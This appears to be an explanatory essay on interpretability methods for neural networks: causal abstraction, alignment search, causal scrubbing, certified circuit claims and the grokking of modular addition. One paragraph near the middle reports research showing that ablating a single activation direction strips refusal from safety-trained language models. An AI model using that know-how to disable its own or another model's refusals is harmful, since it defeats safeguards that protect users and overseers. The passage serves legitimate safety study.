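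There are then two ways to get from an input and an intervention to a result in the algorithm's terms. We can run the network with the intervention and translate the states it ends up in. Or we can translate the input and the intervention first, and run the algorithm on those. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both routes always lead to the same result, or, as mathematicians say, if running and translating commute. In symbols,

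τ(N_i(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x)),

where τ is the alignment map, N_i(x) is the full set of states of the network when it runs on input x under intervention i, and A is the algorithm. The equation must hold for every input and for every intervention that the map can translate.

The relation can fail before anyone swaps activations. If a matching pair and a non-matching pair produce the same activations in the units assigned to a gate, no map can recover the gate's value from those activations.

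The swaps use activations recorded from real inputs, so the map only has to cover states that the network reaches. Forcing other values into a network can control its behavior well without explaining it well. The 2025 *Causal Abstraction* paper gives the example of activations that have the same value on every input. Pushing them to a new value might change the output a great deal, but swapping them between inputs would change nothing, so they can't represent a variable of the algorithm.

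Trained networks rarely meet the exact condition on complicated tasks, so researchers use interchange intervention accuracy to measure how close a network comes to it.

### Rotating the activations

The hand-built network has separate units for each pair, but training won't necessarily produce this arrangement. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show what can go wrong. The network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes only if both are 1. It turns the inputs into two activations, adds them, and answers yes if the total is above 1.8.

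For the inputs 0 and 1, the activations are −0.34 and 0.94. For 1 and 1, they are 0.60 and 1.28. An experimenter who thinks that each unit stores one input would copy the first activation from the second case into the first and expect a yes. The total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is no. The network does keep its inputs separate, but if we plot the two activations as a point on a plane, each input has its own axis, rotated 20 degrees from the units' axes. Copying the value along the first rotated axis instead gives a total of 1.88 and the predicted yes.

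In a real network nobody knows the angle, and a layer may have hundreds of dimensions. Distributed alignment search finds a rotation by repeatedly testing and adjusting it. In each test, it rotates the activations from both runs, copies a few of the rotated dimensions from the source to the base, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's answers closer to those the algorithm predicts. The network's weights stay fixed. The experimenter has to choose how many dimensions to swap, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns this number and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

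The 2023 researchers trained three-layer networks on the relation task, with each item coded as a random list of numbers. The networks learned to answer perfectly, even for items that they had not met in training. The researchers then compared three algorithms that differ in what they work out before the final answer. These are the accuracies for swaps in the first layer:

| What the algorithm works out first | Best rotation | Nearest unrotated units | Best units found by search |
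|---|---|---|---|
| The relation in each pair | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| The relation in the first pair only | 99% | 60% | 64% |
| The identity of the first item | 52% | 46% | 50% |

All three algorithms answer every question correctly, so no test of behaviour could choose between them. The swaps rule out the one that stores the identity of the first item. They don't rule out the one that works out only the first pair's relation, nor should they, since a network that works out both relations necessarily works out the first. And the match with the three-gate algorithm appears only after rotation. (The search tried only blocks of neighbouring units, which is presumably why it could do worse than the nearest unrotated units.)

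Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the dimensions for the first pair encoded a relation or only stored the items for a later step to compare. They searched those dimensions for a smaller group that encoded the first item's identity, but the score was at most 51 per cent, about what irrelevant activations would score.

The same check had a different result for BERT, the language model that failed on swapped subjects and objects. The researchers used a version trained to judge whether replacing one word keeps a sentence true. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", but if "not" is added to both, the "car" sentence implies the "taxi" one. They compared BERT with an algorithm that works out how the two words are related, checks for a negation, and combines the results. The algorithm matched BERT's ninth layer on 100 per cent of swaps.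 But the extra check, which the perfect score could not replace, showed that the dimensions for the word relation split almost perfectly into one part for each word, so BERT had apparently stored the two words there without yet comparing them.

The scores need some discounting because they are the best of three runs and come from the same swaps used to search for the rotation. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) avoids the second problem by scoring its rotations on swaps held back from the search. Geiger and colleagues also ran a control on networks with random weights, which can't do the task. The search found nothing in small layers, but accuracy rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because the search had far more random structure to choose from. An alignment map more flexible than a rotation gives the search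 still more freedom.

Rotation can also be too restrictive. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction records which symbol it represents, and its length records the symbol's position in the sequence. No rotation puts direction and length on separate axes. If distributed alignment search fails, the variable may be absent or stored in a form the search doesn't cover.

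### Ablation and faithfulness scores

Interchange interventions need an algorithm with named variables. Without one, researchers can still test which parts of the network matter by disabling some of them, which is called ablation. Gatmiry and colleagues did this when they switched off an attention layer. To test a circuit, a subset of components that supposedly carries out a task, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the network's performance remains. If the full network scores 90 per cent, guessing scores 50, and the circuit alone scores 82, then the circuit recovers 32 of the 40 points above guessing, a faithfulness score of 80 per cent.

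The score depends on what replaces the ablated activations. Researchers often use zero or the average activation over many inputs. In the hand-built network, setting the two units for the second pair to zero makes the network behave as though that pair always matches. Each unit averages 0.25 over all 16 inputs, and setting both to that value makes the network behave as though the pair never matches. If the experimenter tested only inputs whose second pair matches, zeroing the units would make them seem irrelevant, while using their averages would make every answer wrong.

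*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues for resampling, which replaces a component's activations with those from another input chosen at random. The replacements are values the component normally produces, but they have no connection with the original input.

Even with good replacements, a faithfulness score can show that a circuit's components are enough to produce a behaviour without showing what each one computes.

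### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing starts with a full explanation of how a network works and identifies replacements of internal activations that should not change the network's behavior if the explanation is correct. It then makes as many of these replacements as possible at once.

Suppose the hypothesis is that one part of a network checks whether the first number in the input is above 3, another part does the same for the second number, the network answers yes if either check succeeds, and the third number has no influence. Then for the input 5, 6, 7, we can replace the activations of the first part with those from the input 8, 0, 4, because 5 and 8 are both above 3. We can replace activations that depend only on the third number with those from any input. The procedure works backwards from the output, choosing new random inputs at each step. If the hypothesis is right and complete,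 the network should perform as well as before.

In the relation task, an interchange intervention replaces a non-matching second pair with a matching one, and the answer should change if the hypothesis is right. Causal scrubbing would instead substitute another non-matching pair and scramble everything the hypothesis leaves out, and the answer should stay the same. The scrambling makes causal scrubbing better at exposing parts of the computation that the hypothesis omits, but the method never tests whether changing a variable changes the answer as the algorithm predicts.

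Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The main hypothesis was that two attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) check that the string opens correctly and has equal numbers of both kinds of parenthesis, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. When details of how the first two heads do this were added, the hypothesis recovered 88 per cent of the network's performance. With details of the third head instead, it recovered 84 per cent. With both sets of details, it recovered 72 per cent, because each detail was only roughly right and the small errors added up. The replacements in that test combined as many as 51 different inputs in a single run.

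The other test concerned induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. Researchers had described them as a simple circuit, but in a two-layer language model that description recovered only 35 per cent of performance on text where copying tends to help. Redwood Research raised this to 86 per cent with a description that let the heads match three consecutive words or word fragments and let information flow along several additional paths.

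Passing the test isn't conclusive either. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which of them a component detects. A hypothesis can also score too well if it leaves out components that suppress a heuristic, because scrubbing disables those components and makes the heuristic look more effective than it is.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, later wrote that the project's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy. A reply in the same discussion reports that explanations of some tiny arithmetic networks held up well under scrubbing, which is compatible with Shlegeris's view. Scrubbing does measure how much an explanation leaves out, and the explanations tested in language models often left out a lot.

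### Thirty networks with the same answers

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask how many interventions are needed to establish a claim about a network's internal workings. One of their experiments used 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry activations from one step to the next. Each network had six recurrent units and learned to output whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 were correct on all 64 binary sequences of length six, so no further behavioural test was possible at that length.

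To find out which units carried the running result, the researchers had the network read three base digits, replaced some of its activations with those from a run on three different source digits, and then gave it three more digits to read. Suppose the base digits are 100, the source digits are 110, and the remaining digits are 010. The base sequence 100010 has two 1s, so the normal answer is "even". If the replaced units carry the running result, the network should continue from "even", the result for 110, add the single 1 in 010, and answer "odd".

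With only 512 combinations of digits and 64 sets of units, the researchers could calculate every success rate exactly. They defined circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. Circuit size was two units in 10 of the networks, three units in 19, and four units in one.

He and colleagues conclude that networks with equal accuracy can have different circuits, which seems right if a circuit means a set of units. But the networks might still use the same algorithm. They might all keep a running result and update it with each digit, while spreading that result over different numbers of units, as the rotated network above spread each input over two. The experiment can't settle this because it swapped whole units.

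Circuit size also depends on the threshold. In the second half of one language model's training, the success rate of the best pair of attention heads fell from 95.8 per cent to 93.7 and later rose to 96.3. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the circuit size went from two heads to three and back to two, although the model's accuracy on the task barely changed.

The researchers tested that model and five others of the same design on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is Mary. At the 90 per cent threshold, OpenAI's GPT-2 small needed three heads. The other five models, which Stanford researchers had trained from different random starting weights, needed two each. The search covered every single head and every pair among the 144 heads in each model, so no smaller set reaches the threshold.

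### What certainty costs

Most networks have too many possible inputs to test them all, so researchers estimate success rates from a sample. They often test many candidate circuits on the same prompts and report the best, which favours candidates that happen to do well on those prompts. When the best candidate's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, He and colleagues found that this procedure still produced a false success 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent with 2,000.

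Their alternative is a certificate. The experimenter keeps intervening until the evidence is strong enough, under a stopping rule that limits the chance of ever certifying a false claim to a chosen level α, usually 5 per cent. They proved that any such procedure that is sure to certify a true claim in the end needs, on average, at least

log(1/α)/D*

interventions. The top of the fraction is the amount of evidence required, which for α = 0.05 means making the truth 20 times better supported than the alternative (the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3). The bottom is the average amount of evidence from one intervention, measured against whichever false alternative is hardest to distinguish from the truth.

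For example, suppose the claim is that some set of up to three units succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time, and the best set's true success rate is 94 per cent. The hardest alternative to rule out is a rate of exactly 90 per cent. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 94 over 90 per cent by 0.94/0.90, or about 1.04, and each failure multiplies them by 0.06/0.10, or 0.6. A typical 100 interventions bring 94 successes and 6 failures, multiplying the odds by about 2.8. At that rate, it takes 293 interventions to multiply the odds by 20. In one of the recurrent networks, taken partway through training, the certificate took about 1,280 interventions, partly because the right set also had to be found among 42 candidates.

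The number of interventions needed rises roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true success rate and the threshold. If the best set succeeded 91 per cent of the time, the minimum would be about 5,200 interventions, and the certificate took about 22,500.

### Registering claims in advance

The researchers then applied the method to seven language models trained to follow instructions, with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). The tasks were completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, recalling capital cities, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, the researchers searched for small candidate sets of attention heads and estimated their success rates in a trial run. Before the real test, they recorded each claim in a file, along with the number of interventions they expected it to need.

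They registered 224 claims, each stating that some set of heads, no larger than a given size, has a success rate above a given threshold. They left one untested because they predicted it would need more interventions than their limit allowed. Of the other 223, they certified 220, using between 32 and 45,329 interventions for each. For 89 per cent of these, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range, which was meant to cover 80 per cent. Every certified set also exceeded its threshold on a fresh sample of prompts.

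The three failures all involved the smallest model and a threshold of 98 per cent. The claims may well be true, because the sets that the researchers tested most had success rates between 98.04 and 98.10 per cent. By the formula, distinguishing 98.04 from 98 per cent takes more than 700,000 interventions, and the budget was 200,000.

Showing that a circuit is as small as possible takes many more interventions than showing that it is sufficient. Finding one set of three heads that works shows that three are enough, but showing that two are not enough requires ruling out every pair. The models tested had between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs, and testing them took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions per model. The researchers determined the exact circuit size in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. For recalling capitals, it was two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and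 three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family, though all three models were at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

These results are good evidence that claims about components can meet the statistical standards of other experimental sciences. Researchers can use any method to search for candidates, because the certificate relies only on interventions made after a candidate is proposed.

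### From components to algorithms

Even a certified claim that three heads carry an answer doesn't describe the algorithm that produces it. In the sentence about Mary and John, the researchers swapped activations only at the last word, so the certificate doesn't cover how the model detected that John appeared twice, or what the rest of the network did with the three heads' output. In the recurrent networks, a swap can show that two units carry the running result without showing how the next digit changes it.

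Another of the paper's certificates has the same limit. In models trained to refuse harmful requests, refusal appears to rely on a single direction in the activations. For each of the five models that refused most such requests, He and colleagues certified that removing some direction makes the model answer more than 90 per cent of harmful requests without refusing, using no more than 200 interventions per model. The models had refused between 65 and 91 per cent of these requests, and with the direction removed they refused at most 1.4 per cent. This shows what refusal depends on, but not how a model works out that a request is harmful.

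The three-gate algorithm is more detailed, because it specifies two intermediate results and how they combine. But it treats comparing two items as a single step, so even a perfect match would not show how the network compares them. To show that a network adds by carrying, an experimenter would have to find a carry for every column, show that it depends on the digits in that column and on the previous carry, and show that changing it changes the next digit and nothing else. These findings would have to hold far more than 90 per cent of the time, because a procedure that gets one column in ten wrong is unreliable on long numbers.

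Even then, the swaps would test only a sample of inputs. A guarantee for every input requires a proof, which a good explanation of the network can shorten, and this is the idea behind compact proofs. The swaps also wouldn't rule out that another algorithm, under a different alignment map, could pass the same tests.

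## How an intervention test can succeed on the wrong algorithm

Every interchange intervention tests an algorithm together with an alignment map. If the network's answers change as the algorithm predicts, the success may come from the map rather than from the network following the algorithm. Philosophers have debated a version of this problem since the 1980s, using rocks and walls as examples instead of neural networks.

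### Computing rocks

In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that almost any physical object implements almost any simple computation. A rock's atoms keep moving, so at four successive moments the rock is in four different states, r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we count r1 and r3 as state A, and r2 and r4 as state B, the rock passes through A, B, A and B, just like a machine that alternates between those two states. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure.

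The match comes entirely from labels that we chose after seeing what the rock did, so it doesn't show what the rock would have done from a different starting state. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that, for a physical system to implement a computation, each part of the computation's state must correspond to a separate part of the system, and those physical parts must affect one another as the computation requires, even in situations that never arise. A rock will almost certainly fail this test for any interesting computation.

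Causal abstraction has a similar requirement, that interventions on the network and on the algorithm have matching effects. But this requirement is weaker than it looks if we are free to choose what counts as a part. Geiger and colleagues show this with a second circuit for judging whether two pairs have the same relation. It has only two internal values. One records whether the first pair match, and the other is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four items. No part of the circuit records whether the second pair match, but we can still calculate this because the second pair match exactly when the two internal values are equal.

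Suppose the alignment map recodes the circuit's two values as "the first pair match" and "the two values are equal". For the base input 1, 1, 0, 1, the circuit's values are 1 and 0, which the map leaves unchanged. For the source input 0, 1, 1, 1, they are 0 and 0, which the map recodes as 0 and 1. If we copy the second recoded value from the source to the base, we get 1 and 1. These decode to circuit values of 1 and 1, so the answer changes from no to yes. The three-gate algorithm correctly predicts this change and the result of every other swap, so the circuit gets a perfect score for a variable that none of its parts holds.

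### When any map is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that recoding can make almost any algorithm fit. Their theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we could with all finite texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- For every layer and every answer, some setting of the layer's activations leads to that answer.
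- The network has room for the algorithm, with a unit for each variable in the right order and a spare unit in each layer.
- The network already does the task correctly.

Under these conditions, any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network is a causal abstraction of it under some alignment map, at least for swaps that use activations from real inputs.

The proof builds a reversible map one layer at a time, turning each layer's activations into a new list of numbers of the same length. The inputs are countable, so there are more real numbers than inputs, and we can choose the map so that each number in the list takes a different value for every input. Any single number then identifies the whole input, so we can assign one number to each variable and work out the variable's value from it.

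Suppose we copy one of these numbers from the source to the base. The list now contains one number that identifies the source and others that identify the base. No ordinary input produces this mixed list, so we can have the map decode it as any unused activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. If we do this for every possible mixture, the map contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network only needs to have some activations that lead to each answer.

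Geiger and colleagues treat the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because it works even when the account of implementation requires matching causes and effects. The experiments matter as much as the proof, because the proof relies on numbers with unlimited precision, which no computer stores, and because a map can exist without anyone being able to find it.

### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained model

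Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the alignment map instead of a rotation, and trained it to make the swaps succeed. They first tested a three-layer network trained on the relation task. The scores for the algorithms that compare pairs fell sharply in the third layer when the map was a rotation, but were nearly perfect in every layer with the flexible maps. The most flexible map still scored above 80 per cent on a network with random weights, which can't do the task.

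The algorithm that stores the identity of the first item scored lower, at about 50 per cent even with a flexible map. The map got over 99 per cent of its training swaps right when there were only 1,000 of them, but no more than 55 per cent when there were 1,280,000. It could memorise a small set, but it seems to have been too small to represent the very complicated map that the theorem describes.

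The next experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences about two people, such as one in which John gives a drink to Mary. The algorithm records which of the two names appears again and outputs the other one. At every model size, a flexible map reached 100 per cent on models with random weights. It also aligned the algorithm, though less well, with the trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learned the task.

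The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers had a nearly perfect score before the first step and throughout training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only when the model was fully trained.

A model with random weights doesn't choose the correct answer, so a perfect score on it can't mean that it identifies the repeated name and uses it to choose. The map must have learned to do this itself from the activations, which still contain the names in scrambled form. The test sentences were not in the map's training data, so it had not simply memorised them. But the names in them had appeared in that data, which turned out to matter.

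### Counting the rival explanations

Rivals can also arise without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found large numbers of them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's units as logic gates that fit its activations, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in all.

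Many algorithms can fit the same network because a unit's function depends on the cut-off above which we count its activation as a 1. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only the second is 1, 0.6 when only the first is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. With a cut-off of 0.2, the unit computes "at least one input is 1". With a cut-off of 0.5 it copies the first input, and with a cut-off of 0.8 it computes "both inputs are 1". The choice for one unit also affects the possible labels for the next.

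The researchers also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. They counted 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth might implement, and tested two of them. One checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true. The other checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and outputs 1 if both conditions hold. Under interchange interventions, 159 different ways of placing these algorithms in the network scored perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

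When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of rival explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement about algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places in the network as two incompatible explanations. XOR is also an unusually easy test. It has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to be wrong. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the effect levelled off after four gates. The problem also appeared in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where Méloux and colleagues found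 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers alone.

### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also mislead researchers about where a network stores information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing activations along a direction can make a network behave as though a feature had changed, even though the effect comes from a pathway that is normally inactive.

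A three-unit network that reads a number and outputs the same number can illustrate this. The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second unit is 0 for every input, but changing it would add twice its new value to the output. The third unit copies the input and passes it to the output. For the input 1, the activations are 1, 0, 1 and the output is 1. For the input 5, they are 5, 0, 5 and the output is 5.

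Suppose an experimenter suspects that the network stores its number as the average of the first two units. This average is 0.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. To copy it from the second case to the first, the experimenter raises both units by 2, leaving the difference between them unchanged. The activations become 3, 2, 1 and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap succeeds perfectly, and would for any two numbers, although the network never uses either of the first two units. It succeeds because the information comes from the idle copy in the first unit and the swap switches on the second unit accordingly.

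Makelov and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should stop using such interventions, and they discuss what further evidence would show that a direction is the right one. In the example, we could set the first two units to zero. The network would still answer correctly using the third unit, which would show that it doesn't store its number in the first two.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that it covers intuitive explanations that researchers would want to keep, including some that Makelov and colleagues consider sound. They also argue that the illusions reported in practice come from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. These objections concern how to recognise an illusion and how often one occurs,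 so the three-unit network still shows that a false account of which units a network uses can get a perfect swap score.

### Allowing only linear maps

An obvious response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only rotations and similar linear maps. This would rule out the recoding of the second circuit, because no rotation of that circuit's two values passes every swap.

The best evidence for the restriction comes from networks whose algorithm the experimenters chose. Sutter and colleagues used a task with three pairs of items, where the answer is yes if the items in the second pair match each other and so do the items in at least one other pair. One algorithm checks whether the first and second pairs are both matches and whether the second and third are both matches, and answers yes if either is true. The other checks whether the second pair is a match and whether at least one of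 the other pairs is, and answers yes if both are true. The researchers trained a separate network to use each algorithm by including swaps in the training.

With rotations, which are linear, the algorithm that each network had learned scored about 100 per cent in the layer chosen for that algorithm. The rival algorithm scored about 75 per cent in one network and 65 per cent in the other. With flexible maps, both algorithms scored nearly 100 per cent in both networks, so only the linear test identified the right algorithm.

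But this experiment doesn't show that networks store their variables linearly without being trained to, because the training required the chosen variables to occupy separate units, the simplest kind of linear arrangement. One reason to expect linear arrangements in other networks is that each layer begins by taking weighted sums, so later layers can easily use information in linear form. The layers also apply non-linear steps, though, and nothing guarantees that a network won't use more complicated codes. An experimenter who assumes linearity also can't use the resulting scores as independent evidence for it.

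The small recurrent networks that store a symbol as a direction and its position as a length are a clear counterexample, but examples from language models are less clear. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues cite as evidence against linear codes. Distributed alignment search could still find the circle, because a rotation can give it two axes of its own. Geiger and colleagues report that nobody has yet found a variable in a pretrained large language model that affects its behaviour and has a truly non-linear code.

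Requiring a linear map isn't strict enough either, since the misleading swap in the three-unit network used one. In the Pythia experiments, rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may have learned part of the task. One alternative is to allow complicated maps but penalise their complexity, for instance by description length. Researchers who trained probes faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity and, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled it.

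### Accepting several explanations

Perhaps we don't need a single correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, so physicists can use either to calculate the path of a ball. In their reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly by arguing that its explanations still allow prediction and control.

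This seems right for many of the rival explanations of XOR. If two of them make the same predictions for every input and every change an engineer might make, choosing between them may not matter in practice. The three-unit network is different, because the false explanation predicts that setting the first two units to zero will stop the network from giving the right answer.

Control alone is also too easy to achieve. The flexible maps gave experimenters perfect control over randomly weighted language models, but only because the maps supplied the procedure that the models lacked. The pragmatic view needs to require that an explanation make predictions about cases that were not used to build it.

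### Predicting new cases

Geiger and colleagues make this demand without tightening the definition of implementation. They accept that the second circuit implements the three-gate algorithm, because the recoded swaps provide real control over it. But they argue that a true claim of implementation may explain very little. People usually want to know what a system will do with untested inputs or after further learning, rather than understand one fixed set of answers.

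Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the child should also succeed with a pair of arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. A failure would suggest that the child's method works only for shapes and faces and isn't based on a general idea of sameness. For a network, we can draw this prediction from the explanation only if the new items put the network in the states that the alignment map picks out. We have no reason to expect this if the map has little to do with how the network processes its inputs.

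Sutter and colleagues' language-model experiment directly tests this idea. When they trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it no longer aligned the algorithm with the randomly weighted 410-million-parameter model. On the fully trained model, the score stayed perfect with the flexible map and reasonably high with a rotation. Changing the names therefore distinguished a model that could do the task from one that couldn't, which the original test had failed to do, but it did not show that the trained model used this particular algorithm. In the task with three pairs, the flexible maps gave both algorithms high scores even on fresh random inputs, so new inputs of the same kind may not differ enough from the training inputs to tell the algorithms apart.

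In a larger study, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing a mechanism helps to predict a model's mistakes. They used five tasks and an 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3. One task was to judge whether a price fell between two limits. The known algorithm checks the price against each limit and answers yes if it passes both checks.

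The researchers located each algorithm's variables with distributed alignment search on familiar questions. They then used a method they called counterfactual simulation to predict whether the model would answer an unfamiliar question correctly. They copied a variable's activations from that question into questions the model had already answered correctly. If the answers changed as the algorithm predicted, the model was probably still using its usual method, so they predicted a correct answer.

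The researchers compared counterfactual simulation with earlier methods that use the model's confidence or an ordinary probe. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On familiar price questions, a probe on the last word of the prompt scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the researchers changed the currency format, such as from dollars to Turkish lira, the probe fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. Many features apparently correlate with correct answers under familiar conditions, but the features the model uses to reach its answers are more reliable when conditions change.

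Across the unfamiliar settings, counterfactual simulation improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over the earlier methods and was the best method in eight of ten settings. It helped most where researchers already knew the algorithm well. On familiar multiple-choice questions about many academic subjects, where researchers knew very little about the algorithm, the model's confidence was at least as good a guide. Confidence also did better on an instruction-following task with longer prompts, scoring 0.931 against 0.860 for counterfactual simulation.

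This is good evidence that intervention findings can be informative about new cases, but weaker evidence about how to choose between rival maps, since the study used only linear maps and did not compare complete algorithms. The most useful result for that choice is that variables with higher swap scores (interchange intervention accuracy) usually gave better predictions of correctness, though the relationship disappeared as scores approached 100 per cent. Some activations in early layers had very high swap scores but were still poor predictors, probably because the model computed them properly whether or not its final answer was right. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two candidates have similar swap scores, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts the model's correctness.

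### Learning related tasks

An explanation should also help predict what a network will learn easily, so we can judge a proposed algorithm by how fast the network learns related tasks that need the same intermediate results.

For example, suppose we train each of the two circuits for comparing pairs to answer a new question, whether the second pair match. We add a unit to each circuit that takes a weighted sum of the internal values and outputs yes above some threshold. In the three-gate circuit, one internal value is already the answer, so training only has to give it a large weight. In the second circuit, the new unit has to output yes when the two internal values are equal and no when they differ, which no weighted sum with a single threshold can do. Training would have to change earlier parts of the circuit or add more units, which would probably take longer. Learning speed could then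 distinguish the two circuits even though a flexible map can't.

How fast a network learns a related task depends not only on its algorithm but also on its size, its training procedure and what else it has already learned. A fair test would need a comparison network of the same design and accuracy that doesn't use the proposed algorithm, and experimenters can rarely be sure they have one. Like a successful probe, fast learning might show only that the network holds useful information. The most informative test would use related tasks that networks with rival algorithms should learn at different speeds, and experimenters would choose those tasks before training begins.

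## Networks trained on modular addition

Modular addition is the best-studied case in which researchers have credited a network with a definite algorithm. It works like adding hours on a clock. A six-hour meeting that starts at 8 o'clock ends at 2, because the hours start again after 12. Mathematicians write this as 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12), and call 12, the number at which counting starts again, the modulus.

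Addition modulo 113 uses only the numbers 0 to 112, so a researcher can test a network on all 12,769 ordered pairs. If the network gets them all right, the only open question is how it computes the answers.

### Grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30 per cent of these pairs and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn that 5 comes after 4. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums quickly rose to nearly 100 per cent.

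Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking", a word the novelist Robert Heinlein invented for deep understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that someone discovered it after leaving a training run going while on holiday.

As with Shintani's two-digit sums, correct answers on unseen pairs show that the network has not just memorized the training sums, but it could still be relying on cues that each work for many sums.

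The 2023 study used a network that was tiny even for its time. Later researchers have revised its account of the algorithm, but they still start from its evidence.

### Adding angles

One way to add numbers modulo 12 is to add their angles on a clock dial, where each hour is 30 degrees. For 8 + 6, the angles are 240 and 180 degrees, which add up to 420. That is a full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

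A network can store an angle as a pair of coordinates, its cosine and sine. These are −0.5 and −0.87 for 8, and −1 and 0 for 6. Two standard formulas give the coordinates of the total:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The results are 0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of 60 degrees. To use these formulas, the network has to multiply values from one input by values from the other.

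It then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the total. The right answer scores 1, but with 113 numbers on the circle, its neighbours score 0.998, so a slight error could make the network choose one of them. The network can avoid this by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. On a circle with frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves it k/113 of a full turn. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we add the scores from these five circles with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and those same neighbours get about −2.

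### The evidence for circles

Nanda and colleagues first looked for repeating patterns in the weights and activations. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves, and found that only six of 56 possible frequencies were prominent in the learned codes for the input numbers. Later parts of the network made significant use of only five. Of the 512 units in the layer after attention, 433 each mostly followed waves of a single frequency. The weights from these units to the output scores consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The researchers read the activations along the ten corresponding directions and found the sine and cosine of a + b, which explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation.

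A network could contain these patterns without using them, so the researchers also removed parts of the computation, a method called ablation, and measured the change in the network's loss. The loss is a penalty that is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions from the activations raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

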